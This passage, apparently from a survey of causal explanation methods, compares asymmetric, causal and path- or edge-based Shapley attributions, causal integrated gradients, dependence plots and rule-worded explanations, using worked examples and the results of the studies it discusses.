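The result (2, 4) comes from *asymmetric* Shapley values, which average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. They can use either conditional or interventional expectations. In the chain, only the order x₁, x₂ remains, so x₁ gets full credit for its indirect effect of 2 points. In the fork, only the reverse order remains, and x₁ gets no credit. In the confounder and the cycle, neither feature has to come first, so the average includes both orders.

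Bucur (2025), in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a presentation by one of Heskes's co-authors, tabulates the patterns for all five methods. With the numbers above, the scores for (x₁, x₂) are:

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
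| Causal | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |

In every cell, all the credit for x₁ is indirect and all the credit for x₂ is direct. The confounder column shows the weakness of the asymmetric conditional scores, which give x₁ a point even though changing x₁ would affect neither x₂ nor the output.

### Giving priority to root causes

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) introduced the asymmetric scores in their conditional version. Ordinary Shapley values satisfy a symmetry condition, which requires two features to get the same score if they add the same amount to every group of other features. Frye and colleagues object to this condition when one feature completely determines another. The two then carry identical information and must share the credit equally, although an analyst might want to give all of it to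 the cause. Asymmetric scores drop the symmetry condition, but they still add up to the right total, and a feature that never adds anything still scores zero.

The analyst can favour root causes by putting causes before their effects, or immediate causes by putting effects first, so that a root cause gets credit only for what its effects leave unexplained. Frye and colleagues use a variant of the second ordering to test for discrimination, since the law or an auditor may allow gender to influence a decision only through certain variables.

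They applied the first ordering to a neural network that predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status, and left the order within each group open. Each feature's score was its share of the model's accuracy over the whole dataset. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy. That is substantial, because the network was right 85% of the time and always predicting the larger income class would be right 76% of the time. An auditor would learn from this that sex predicts income through features such as marital status and working hours, an effect that the marginal scores attribute to those features instead of to sex.

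However, asymmetric scores can change abruptly when an analyst adds an arrow to the graph. Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5. Knowing one feature doesn't change that average, so whichever feature comes second gets all the credit. When the output is 1, averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25.

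If the analyst draws an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero, the data and the model do not change, and the causal scores stay at 0.25 each. The asymmetric scores change to 0 for x₁, the supposed root cause, and 0.5 for x₂, because the arrow allows only one order of the features. Heskes and colleagues also trained neural networks on small samples with links of varying strength. The causal scores for the two features moved apart gradually as the link grew stronger, while the asymmetric scores were already far apart at a strength of zero.

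They therefore suggest asymmetric scores where causes clearly come earlier in time, and symmetric ones where the analyst is less sure of the graph. The symmetric scores also have a drawback, because half of the orders in a chain put the effect before its cause. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises symmetric scores for this mismatch with how the data arose, and assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead.

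### Working with a partial order

With a complete causal graph and no hidden common causes, a computer can simulate an intervention by going through the features in causal order. It keeps the chosen features at their set values and draws each of the others from its usual distribution, given its direct causes:

$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S)) = \prod_{j\in\bar S} P(X_j \mid \text{direct causes of } X_j)$$

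Few users have such a graph, so Heskes and colleagues instead ask them to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, the user also states whether the features share a hidden common cause or influence one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group if they influence one another, but not if they only share a common cause.

Marginal and conditional scores are special cases of this scheme in which all the features are in one group. The scores are marginal if the features share a hidden common cause, and conditional if they influence one another. An analyst who uses either kind of score to explain the effects of real features is therefore making a fairly extreme causal assumption.

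*shapr* (2025) describes a software package for R and Python that computes both causal and asymmetric scores. Users have to supply the order and the information about common causes, and the package switches these options off by default. Because the order is a matter of judgement, users can try several. Bucur cites a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 that considered three plausible partial graphs.

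### Bike rentals and what people find normal

The original demonstration used data on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Heskes and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees to predict each day's rentals from seven features: the number of days since the start of 2011, two features for the time of year, and four for the weather. They put the long-term trend first in the causal order, then the season, then the weather, and allowed the weather variables to influence one another. The marginal scores attributed the predictions mainly to temperature, while the causal scores attributed much more of the difference between busy summers and quiet winters to the season.

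The difference is clearest on two days in 2012, one in October and one in December. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores for season and temperature were nearly the same on the two days, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

A hypothetical model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree and uses no other feature. The average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 18 in October and 6 in December. At 13 degrees, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than its yearly average in either month.

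| Scores | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | +150 | −350 | −450 | +250 |
| Asymmetric causal | +300 | −500 | −900 | +700 |

Heskes and colleagues use *norm theory*, a psychological theory by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, to argue that the causal explanations are better. In this theory, people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on the context. For example, someone who knows it is December will compare a temperature of 13 degrees with the temperatures on other December days.

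The theory supports considering context, but this is weaker than supporting causal Shapley values. Marginal scores can also account for context if the analyst changes the baseline, as in the question about men of Hans's age. With December days as the baseline, the marginal score for temperature is +700, and no causal graph is needed. A graph is more useful when the question is about the effect of the season.

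Psychology doesn't settle which version to use either. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory that people judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orders, and another that people mostly credit or blame the root cause in a chain of events, which favours the asymmetric scores. They did not test their explanations on people, and they call for user studies.

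The choice also matters less when features are only weakly related. In a second example, a small neural network distinguished healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, and the marginal and causal scores were similar. Only the asymmetric scores clearly shifted credit to APOE4, a genetic risk factor that acts partly through the protein amyloid beta.

### A robot and a lever

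*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) tried the method on a neural network that had learned by trial and error to make a robot arm move a lever to a target angle. Its eight inputs were three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distance to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its outputs moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper.

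Remman and colleagues compared causal scores with those of KernelSHAP, a standard program for marginal scores, at three moments: pushing the lever, grasping it and pulling it. They call the causal method "causal SHAP", but the paper *Causal SHAP* (2025) describes a different method, which weights the scores by estimated causal strengths. The causal scores generally gave more credit to the joint angles and less to the distances than KernelSHAP did. During the pull, the two distances received over half of KernelSHAP's total credit for three of the four outputs. The researchers find the causal result more sensible, because the joints determine where the gripper is and are what the network controls.

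The scores for the grasp are harder to defend, because the lever's current angle had the lowest causal score of all the inputs, even though the robot needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. Remman and colleagues think the method gave some of the lever's credit to features earlier in the causal order. They had placed the joints before the lever, which is reasonable once the arm is moving the lever. But before the grasp, the lever's position determines where the arm goes, so the lever arguably influences the joints. A single causal order may therefore be wrong for part of the task.

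The software also required the researchers to describe the robot inaccurately. The target angle is independent of everything else, but it needed a place in the order, so they put it first. They also had to let the joints affect the gripper's opening. The scores for the target were about the same with both methods, which suggests that its false position did little harm. The comparison involved no human participants, so the claim that causal explanations agree better with human intuition is the researchers' judgement.

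### From the output to the outcome

The same formula can explain a real outcome. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the model's output with an outcome Y, such as whether customers keep a video subscription. The value function becomes

$$v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

and the scores are called *do-Shapley values*. Jung and colleagues prove that these are the only scores with four properties. The scores add up to the effect of setting all the features, and causally irrelevant features score zero. Features with equal causal power get equal scores. For any group of features, the sum of the scores also approximates the effect of setting that group. The proof doesn't decide between symmetric and asymmetric scores, because equal treatment is one of its premises.

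An analyst with only past records can estimate causal effects only if they are *identifiable*, meaning that the causal graph and the data together determine them. Hidden common causes can prevent this. If an unrecorded illness affects both diet and health, the analyst may be unable to tell how much of the association between them is due to diet's effect on health.

Jung and colleagues prove that all the necessary effects are identifiable if no feature is linked to one of its direct effects through hidden common causes. Witter and colleagues show that the scores are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable. With 20 features, this means checking 20 effects instead of more than a million. Their method also saves computation when some interventions are redundant. In the chain, for example, setting x₁ makes no difference once x₂ is fixed.

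In simulations, Jung and colleagues ranked features using their best estimator and using conditional Shapley values. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.8 to 1.0 for their estimator and −0.74 to 0.52 for the conditional values. They used do-Shapley values to define the true ranking, so the experiment tests whether the estimator works and shows how far the conditional ranking can differ from the do-Shapley ranking.

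Parafita and colleagues make the calculation more practical by training one structural causal model on the data and using it for every intervention. They assume that the user knows the graph, and they warn that errors in it affect the scores. They also deal with the part of an outcome that the features do not explain. If the noise simply adds to the outcome and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and a feature, the noise gets a score of its own:

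$$\phi_{\text{noise}} = y - E[Y \mid \text{direct causes of } Y]$$

If Hans's predicted mobility of 27.6 is the average for people in his state of health, the noise contributes 26.2 − 27.6 = −1.4.

### Credit for a feature that the model does not use

In the chain, the causal score of x₁ is 1, although x₁ does not appear in the model's formula. An engineer who took the score to mean that the model uses x₁ would be wrong, since deleting x₁ from the inputs would leave every output unchanged. Janzing and colleagues criticized conditional scores for the same reason, that they can be nonzero for features the model does not use.

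One can reply with Basu's distinction between the two questions about a prediction. Crediting an unused feature is right if the question is what *caused* the output. This reply works if the reader knows which question the score answers. *Null importance* (2026) makes the related point that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function. An unused input gets a marginal score of zero, while a feature gets a causal score of zero if changing it in the world would never affect the output. A zero score does not prove that either condition holds, since contributions can cancel out.

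Reporting the direct and indirect parts of the score separately removes much of the danger. If the model does not use a feature, putting the patient's value into the formula changes nothing, so the direct part is zero in every order. For x₁, an engineer can see that the direct part is 0, and a reader interested in root causes can see that the indirect part is 1.

A remaining difficulty is that the scores depend on which causes are listed. Basu notes that adding the parents' genes to the lung cancer example changes the scores of the patient's own genes and smoking. In the chain, suppose x₁ has a cause x₀ that acts only through x₁, and that setting x₀ alone would raise the expected output by 0.6. Including x₀ changes the scores from 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂ to 0.2 for x₀, 0.9 for x₁ and 4.9 for x₂, although the model, the person and the causal relations are the same. Jung and colleagues also let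 users shorten the list to give credit only to direct causes. If only x₂ is listed, it gets all 6 points.

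## Splitting an effect by path or by edge

The indirect part of a causal Shapley value is a single number, even when it combines effects along several paths. Suppose a patient's age indirectly lowers their predicted mobility by 6 points. A doctor would want to know whether the effect runs through nutrition, muscle strength or something else, because each calls for a different treatment. Several methods therefore assign credit to the arrows of the causal graph as well as to the features.

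### Credit that flows along the arrows

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) treats each arrow as a channel that carries a feature's value to whatever depends on it. Every channel starts with a baseline person's value. Opening a channel passes on the explained person's value instead, and the arrow gets credit for the resulting change in the output.

In the earlier example of the 90-year-old patient, where the model is 30 + 0.4 × health − 0.1 × age, age accounts for 15 of the 20 points by which the patient's health is below average. Other causes account for the remaining 5, so the graph needs an extra arrow into health to represent them.

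| Arrow | Credit |
| --- | --- |
| Age → output | −3 |
| Age → health | −6 |
| Other causes → health | −2 |
| Health → output | −8 |

The credit entering health (−6 and −2) equals the credit leaving it (−8), so any cut through the graph that separates the root causes from the output crosses arrows whose credits add up to −11, the whole difference to be explained. A cut next to the output gives the marginal Shapley values, −3 for age and −8 for health. A cut next to the root causes gives the asymmetric ones, −9 for age and −2 for the other causes. Wang and colleagues call such a cut a *boundary of explanation*, because everything on the output's side of it counts as "the model". On their account, choosing between marginal and asymmetric scores means choosing where to put the boundary, and crediting the arrows makes that choice unnecessary.

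The order in which the channels open matters unless the model is linear. For example, the output might be 1 whenever at least one of two inputs is 1. If both inputs change from 0 to 1, closing either channel alone changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. Shapley Flow therefore averages over the orders that follow each path all the way to the output before starting another. Each time a path reaches the output, Shapley Flow credits every arrow along it with the resulting change.

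The restriction to complete paths comes from a condition called boundary consistency, which requires an arrow to have the same credit under every cut that crosses it. Otherwise, drawing the inside of the model in more detail would change the credit of arrows far upstream. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that meets both this condition and adapted versions of three standard Shapley conditions.

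*Recursive Shapley values* reach a similar kind of answer from the top down. Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, illustrate them with two root causes, X₁ and X₂, that both change from 0 to 1:

$$X_3 = 5X_1,\qquad X_4 = X_2,\qquad X_5 = X_2,\qquad Y = X_1 + X_3 + 2X_4 + 2X_5$$

The output Y rises from 0 to 10. The method first divides the 10 points between the root causes, giving 6 to X₁ and 4 to X₂. It then calculates how much X₁ would have received if one of its arrows had not passed on the change, and uses this to divide the 6 points between the arrows, giving 5 to the arrow to X₃ and 1 to the arrow to Y. It repeats this at every feature down to the output. This method is also the only one that satisfies its own conditions: the credit entering each feature must equal the credit leaving it, a redundant arrow gets nothing, equivalent arrows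 get the same credit, and credits combine linearly.

Both methods reproduce Wright's path coefficients in linear models, and they improve on Pearl's natural effects when causes interact. In *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, Singal and Michailidis (2024) consider a cause X₁, a mediator X₂ that copies it, and an outcome equal to X₁ × X₂. When X₁ changes from 0 to 1, so does the outcome, but the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0, as for Pearl's patient who takes aspirin only under treatment. The recursive method assigns 0.5 to each route, so the two effects sum to the total effect of 1.

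But no experiment would show an effect of one half, because opening either route alone changes nothing, and closing either one when both are open removes the whole effect. Wang and colleagues present arrow credits as showing what would happen if a causal link broke. That reading is safe in linear models, but where causes interact, the credit is a fair share of a joint effect, and breaking the link may change the output by much more or much less than that share.

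Wang and colleagues tested their method, Shapley Flow, on linear models, where it recovered the direct and indirect effects without error. The other methods each got at least one of the two wrong, as expected, since none was designed to report both. A more informative test used health records of 9,932 people and a model of the risk of death. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, the marginal score for age was 0.10 and the asymmetric score was 0.16. Shapley Flow traced the difference to an effect of age through blood pressure. The conditional score was −0.26, which makes being older look protective. It was negative because this person's low magnesium suggested someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the expected risk. Wang and colleagues drew the causal graph themselves and describe it as an oversimplification.

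### DAG-SHAP and single-arrow interventions

Adding up flow credits to get one score per feature can count the same effect twice. The credits on the arrows leaving age sum to −9 and those on the arrows leaving health sum to −8. Together they make −17, although the difference is −11, because the 6 points that pass from age through health count in both scores. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* proposes DAG-SHAP, a method that avoids this.

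It relies on an *edge intervention*, which fixes the value that one arrow carries and leaves the other arrows from the same feature alone. A computer could set the age that affects health to 90, for instance, while the model still receives an average age directly. If $S$ is the set of arrows already fixed when arrow e's turn comes, the credit for e is

$$\Psi(e) = \text{average over orders of}\;\; E[f(X)\mid do(S\cup\{e\})] - E[f(X)\mid do(S)]$$

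An order is allowed only if the arrows into each feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the values on its outgoing arrows. For the 90-year-old, the arrow from health to the output now gets −2 instead of −8, because the arrow from age to health already accounts for the other −6. The scores are −9 for age and −2 for health, which add up to −11.

The paper requires four properties of a score:

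- **Causality:** it depends on what changes under interventions, and not on mere correlations.
- **Efficiency:** the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output and the baseline.
- **Externality:** a feature gets credit for working together with its own effects.
- **Exogeneity:** a feature gets credit only for what it contributes itself, and not for what it inherits from its causes.

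It then finds every earlier method lacking at least one of them:

| Method | Missing property | Complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal Shapley values | Causality | They ignore effects through other features |
| Conditional Shapley values | Causality | They let an effect change its cause |
| Causal Shapley values (symmetric) | Causality | They set an effect before its cause |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Externality | A cause always comes before its effects, so it gains nothing from combining with them |
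| Shapley Flow | Efficiency, exogeneity | Credit counts more than once, and only root causes contribute anything new |
| Recursive Shapley values | Efficiency, externality, exogeneity | As for Shapley Flow, and causes get their credit before their effects do |

Some of these complaints are weaker than others. Shapley Flow can credit a feature's own contribution if the graph includes an extra root cause for outside influences on that feature, like the "other causes" of health above. Wang and colleagues added one for every feature in their health data. Shapley Flow's credits also add up correctly across any cut. The complaint about symmetric causal scores is that it makes no sense to set an effect to its observed value while its cause is still unknown. But an intervention by definition overrides a variable's usual causes, so this is an objection to the question and doesn't show that the answer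 is wrong.

The paper's main two-feature example is meant to show a flaw in symmetric causal scores. X₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus another such number, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For the input X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2, the symmetric causal scores are 3/4 for X₁ and 5/4 for X₂. DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2, which the paper presents as correct because X₁ also determines much of X₂.

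These figures take 0 as the starting output, whereas DAG-SHAP's definition starts from the average output, which is 1 here. With that baseline, DAG-SHAP gives both features 1/2, and the symmetric causal scores are 1/4 and 3/4. DAG-SHAP still gives X₁ more credit than the symmetric method does, but X₁ no longer comes out ahead of X₂. (The paper also uses 5/4 for an intermediate average that should be 7/6. This affects the division between X₁'s two arrows but not its total.)

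A second example concerns externality. X₂ is now X₁ multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, and the output is X₁ × X₂. The input is X₁ = X₂ = 1, and X₁ starts at 0. Three orders of the arrows are allowed:

| Order | X₁ → X₂ | X₁ → output | X₂ → output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ → X₂, X₁ → output, X₂ → output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ → X₂, X₂ → output, X₁ → output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ → output, X₁ → X₂, X₂ → output | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
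| Average | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

X₁ gets 2/3 and X₂ gets 1/3, while asymmetric scores would give each 1/2. The difference comes from the second order, in which X₂ already has its full value when X₁ acts directly on the output.

The paper proves that DAG-SHAP has the four properties, but not that it is the only method that does. The same example shows that other methods can have them too. The credits add up correctly and causes act before their effects in every allowed order, so the orders need not be weighted equally. Suppose an analyst thinks that each of the two arrows into the output should be equally likely to come before the other. The second order then has a weight of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. All four properties still hold, but X₁ gets 3/4 and X₂ gets 1/4.

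Which properties to require is also a choice. Frye and colleagues gave up externality to favour root causes, and the flow methods don't produce a single total over all features because they follow credit through the graph. In another of the paper's examples, higher body-mass index raises a person's predicted risk of a heart attack by 5 percentage points on average, and shorter sleep raises it by 4, but together they raise this person's risk by 11 because they reinforce each other. The paper suggests dividing the increase into 6.5 and 4.5, but the model's behaviour doesn't require that division of the extra 2 points.

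DAG-SHAP came closest to the benchmark in tests on one synthetic and two real datasets. With a neural network on the synthetic data, its mean error was 6.84, against 19.80 for marginal scores, 58.75 for symmetric causal scores and 78.92 for asymmetric ones. On US census data its error was 0.12, and the next best was 0.21. However, the researchers created the benchmark by copying each cause so that every copy had one outgoing arrow, then calculating asymmetric causal scores. Setting a copy with one arrow is the same as setting the arrow, so the benchmark assumes DAG-SHAP's kind of intervention. The tests show that the software estimates the intended quantity well, but they leave out the closest competitors, Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values.

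### Causal integrated gradients

All of these methods average over many orders, which becomes slow when there are hundreds of features. *Integrated gradients*, a popular method for neural networks, avoids this by using the model's slopes. It moves every feature in a straight line from its baseline value b to its actual value x, and at each small step it multiplies the feature's change by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. If γᵢ(α) is the value of feature i when a fraction α of the journey is complete, its score is

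$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b) whatever path the features take. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, use this freedom to route the path along the causal graph. If feature 1 causes feature 2, then part of feature 2's movement comes from feature 1 and the rest from other influences. The chain rule of calculus separates them:

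$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{d\alpha} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \gamma_2}{\partial \alpha}}_{\text{other influences}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \gamma_2}{\partial \gamma_1}\frac{d\gamma_1}{d\alpha}}_{\text{through feature 1}}$$

Putting this into the formula for R₂ splits the score in two, and the method moves the part that comes through feature 1 to feature 1. With any number of features, the score becomes

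$$R_i = \underbrace{\int_0^1 m_i\,r_i\,d\alpha}_{\text{direct}} + \sum_j \underbrace{\int_0^1 m_j\,c_{ij}\,t_i\,d\alpha}_{\text{indirect, through feature } j}$$

where j runs over the features that i directly affects. Here $m_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and $c_{ij}$ is the slope of feature j with respect to feature i. The full rate at which feature i changes along the path is $t_i$, and $r_i$ is the part of that rate due to other influences. For the 90-year-old, age rises by 30 years, which contributes −0.1 × 30 = −3 directly and 0.4 × (−0.5) × 30 = −6 through health. Health falls by a further 5 points for other reasons, which contributes 0.4 × (−5) = −2.

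The "direct" part of health's score is therefore −2 here, compared with −5 as a causal Shapley value and −8 as a marginal one. All three values are for the same arrow from health to the output, but the methods differ in how much of the patient's poor health they treat as already explained by age. So a report of a direct effect needs to name its method.

The indirect terms cover only one hop between features. Suppose age affects nutrition, nutrition affects health, and the model uses only health. The formula then credits the effect along this chain to nutrition, because it uses the full change in nutrition, including the part that age caused. A two-hop version credits that part to age instead. Longer versions are possible, and the total is correct at every length, but the number of hops can change which feature looks like the source.

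The method needs a causal graph without loops and a second model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. Michiels and colleagues assume that each feature equals this prediction plus the effect of other influences. If a hidden variable affects both a feature and its cause, the method can wrongly count the hidden variable's influence as part of the feature's direct effect.

#### Agreement with known causal effects

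Michiels and colleagues first generated random causal models with 100 to 1,000 features and trained a simple regression on the resulting data. For each feature, they calculated the true effect of changing it from its baseline to its actual value, with the other root causes known. They then ranked the features by this effect and compared that ranking with the one from each method's scores, using 100 cases in each of five runs. For root causes, the new method's ranking agreed almost perfectly with the true one. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse.

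The new method's advantage in speed is clearer than its advantage in accuracy. It took minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours. To keep the Shapley computation feasible, the researchers used only 10 random orders per case, and 4 in the largest models, so more computing time might have closed the small gap in accuracy. They also gave both methods the true equations, but the new method did almost as well when it had to learn them from data.

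#### Simulated gene regulation

The second experiment used Dyngen, a program that simulates the activity of genes in single cells. The 10,000 simulated cells had 2,548 genes, 48 of which produced *transcription factors*, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A neural network learned to predict how far each cell had developed. Some of the transcription factors drive the simulated development, so a good explanation should rank those factors first.

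Causal integrated gradients scored 97.8 on average over five runs, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. It did better than all seven methods that ignored the graph. Causal Shapley values were too slow to include. Causal integrated gradients had been given the simulation's true graph, which might seem to explain its score, so Michiels and colleagues looked separately at six stages of cell development, each driven by different transcription factors. In all six stages, the method ranked the factors driving that stage significantly higher, although the graph was the same throughout. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did so in two stages and integrated gradients in none.

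#### Interferon stimulation

Michiels and colleagues used real data from the blood cells of eight patients with lupus. Some of the cells had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses, and a neural network learned to recognise the treated cells from the activity of 6,941 genes. The true causal graph is unknown, so the researchers built a graph with 11,737 arrows from OmniPath, a database of published findings. They used a separate method, SCENIC, to identify the transcription factors that responded to interferon.

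Causal integrated gradients ranked these transcription factors higher than DeepSHAP and integrated gradients did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. But it was much worse at finding the genes whose activity had changed most. Such genes made up 34% to 52% of its top ten, depending on cell type, compared with 94% to 100% for the other two methods.

Michiels and colleagues explain that the method looks for regulators at the start of the response, whose own activity often changes little. This is plausible, but the first result does not establish it, because the test compared responsive transcription factors with all other genes, most of which are not transcription factors. A method that moves credit up the graph will tend to favour transcription factors in general, since the arrows start from them. The evidence from the simulation is stronger because the true drivers are known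 there. The researchers recommend the method for finding causes in the data, not for debugging a model, and they note that it may give too little credit to features in the middle of a chain.

### Effects as curves

A score compares one input with one baseline, so it leaves open what would happen at other values. Causal dependence plots, which Joshua Loftus, Lucius Bynum and Sakina Hansen introduced in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023), show the whole range. They extend partial dependence by letting other features respond to the one on the horizontal axis. If Z stands for the mediators and x\* for a reference value, three of the curves are

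$$\text{total: } E[f(x, Z_x)]\qquad \text{direct: } E[f(x, Z_{x^*})]\qquad \text{indirect: } E[f(x^*, Z_x)]$$

These curves plot the averages in Pearl's definitions for every x instead of for a single change. If each person's mediators stay at their observed values instead of at $Z_{x^*}$, the direct curve is the ordinary partial dependence curve.

An invented model predicts mobility as 20 + 0.5 × health + 0.5 × weekly hours of exercise. Exercise improves health up to a point and then harms it, so that health is 10 + 4x − 0.25x² for x hours. Compared with no exercise, the predicted mobility changes as follows:

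| Hours of exercise | Direct | Indirect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| 8 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
| 12 | +6 | +6 | +12 |
| 16 | +8 | 0 | +8 |

Someone who exercises for 4 hours and someone who exercises for 16 both have a total of +8, but a little more exercise would raise the output for the first person and lower it for the second. This difference is visible in the slope of the curve but not in the total alone. The separate curves show that the decline comes entirely through health, since the direct effect rises throughout.

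The plots combine all mediators into one indirect curve, so they do not show which route an effect takes unless the analyst draws a separate curve for each. They also show averages, so opposite responses from different people can cancel out. Calculating how the mediators respond requires equations for them as well as a causal graph.

### Networks that learn the indirect effects

The methods so far add causal knowledge after training, whereas Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, build it into the network. They add a connection between two inputs, which an ordinary network lacks, wherever the causal graph has an arrow between those features. They train the network to preserve the direct, indirect and total effects.

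Suppose a network predicts income from years of education and seniority at work. Its prediction rises by $2,000 for each year of education and by $3,000 for each level of seniority. In reality, each year of education also raises a person's seniority by half a level. An ordinary network has no connection from education to seniority, so entering one more year of education raises the predicted income by $2,000. If the network has that connection, the same change also raises seniority by half a level, and the prediction rises by $3,500. The additional $1,500 is an indirect effect inside the model.

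Reddy and colleagues report that, on synthetic and real data, their networks learned effects closer to the true ones than existing methods did. The approach requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use. The connections also come from the user's graph, so a wrong arrow becomes part of both the model and the explanation.

### What each method reports

All six methods must be given a causal graph. For the methods that produce credits, the sign shows whether a feature's value pushed this particular output above or below the baseline. For the other two, it shows whether the output rises or falls as the feature's value increases.

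| Method | Direct part | Indirect part | Named route | Sign | Graph required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley Flow | Yes, including credit passed on from causes | Yes | Every arrow | Relative to baseline | Complete |
| Recursive Shapley values | Yes, including credit passed on from causes | Yes | Every arrow | Relative to baseline | Complete, with equations |
| DAG-SHAP | Yes, the feature's own contribution only | Yes | Every arrow | Relative to baseline | Complete |
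| Causal integrated gradients | Yes, the feature's own contribution only | Yes, up to a chosen number of hops | The features passed through | Relative to baseline | Complete, with a model of each feature |
| Causal dependence plots | Yes, as a curve | Yes, as a curve | No, mediators combined | Slope at each value | Complete, with equations |
| Networks with connected inputs | Yes | Yes | Connections between inputs | Change in average output | Complete, before training |

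## Explanations worded by rules from a signed causal graph

A doctor who asks why Hans moves badly may prefer a sentence to a table of credits. On the third view, a program uses rules to write that sentence, called a *structural causal explanation*, from a causal graph whose arrows carry signs and strengths. *XAI Establishes a Common Ground Between Machine Learning and Causality* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021), a retitled version of the paper that introduced Hans, justifies the approach with the hypothesis that people already think in terms of such graphs. The rules work the same way if the hypothesis is false.

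### From a why-question to a sentence

The method needs a graph, a table of data and a why-question about one individual. If the individual's value of a variable X is x and the average is $\mu_X$, the question is a comparison:

$$Q_X = R(x,\mu_X),\qquad R\in\{<,>\}$$

For "Why is Hans's mobility bad?", R is "<".

For each arrow from a cause X to an effect Y, the program collects five numbers, which make up a *causal scenario*:

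$$C_{XY} = (\alpha_{X\to Y},\,x,\,y,\,\mu_X,\,\mu_Y)$$

Here $\alpha_{X\to Y}$ is the strength of the arrow, including its sign. In a linear model it is simply the coefficient. Three rules turn the scenario into words:

- **Because:** the cause helps to account for the effect's being high or low. The wording is "Y because of X being high" (or low).
- **Although:** the cause worked in the other direction. The wording is "Y although X is high" (or low).
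- **Mostly:** if Y has several direct causes, this word goes to the one with the largest coefficient, ignoring signs.

The program applies the rules to every arrow into the variable in question. It then asks the same question about each of the direct causes, and stops at variables that have no causes in the graph:

$$E(Q_X) = \big(\text{rules for each arrow } Z\to X,\;\; E(Q_Z) \text{ for each direct cause } Z\big)$$

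Mobility has one direct cause, health, so the program next asks why Hans's health is bad. Health has two direct causes:

| Arrow | Sign | Hans's cause | Hans's effect | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health → mobility | + | Low | Low | Because |
| Age → health | − | High | Low | Mostly because |
| Nutrition → health | + | High | Low | Although |

Together, these give the explanation "Hans's mobility is bad because his health is bad, mostly because his age is high, although his nutrition is good." The graph also has an arrow from age to nutrition, but the program leaves it out because both variables already appear as causes of health. If the doctor asks why Hans is old, the program returns that it has no causal explanation, because no arrow leads into age.

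A person still has to choose suitable words for "high" and "low". Low mobility is "bad", for instance, while a low temperature is "cold".

The wording also depends on who is in the data. In the retitled version, the population is Hans, Jonas and Kurt, whose nutrition values are 75, 90 and 40. The average is 68.3, so Hans counts as eating well. Without Kurt, the average would be 82.5 and Hans would count as eating badly. The program would then give his nutrition as a reason for his poor health, although nothing about Hans or the causal relations had changed.

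### One test for "because" and "although"

Dhami and Kersting restated the rules in 2025 and allowed any reference value φ in place of the average. In their version, "because" applies in two situations. Either the arrow is positive and the cause and effect lie on the same side of their reference values, or the arrow is negative and they lie on opposite sides. "Although" applies in the other cases. Both rules therefore reduce to the sign of one product:

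$$\operatorname{sign}(\alpha_{X\to Y})\times\operatorname{sign}(x-\phi_X)\times\operatorname{sign}(y-\phi_Y)$$

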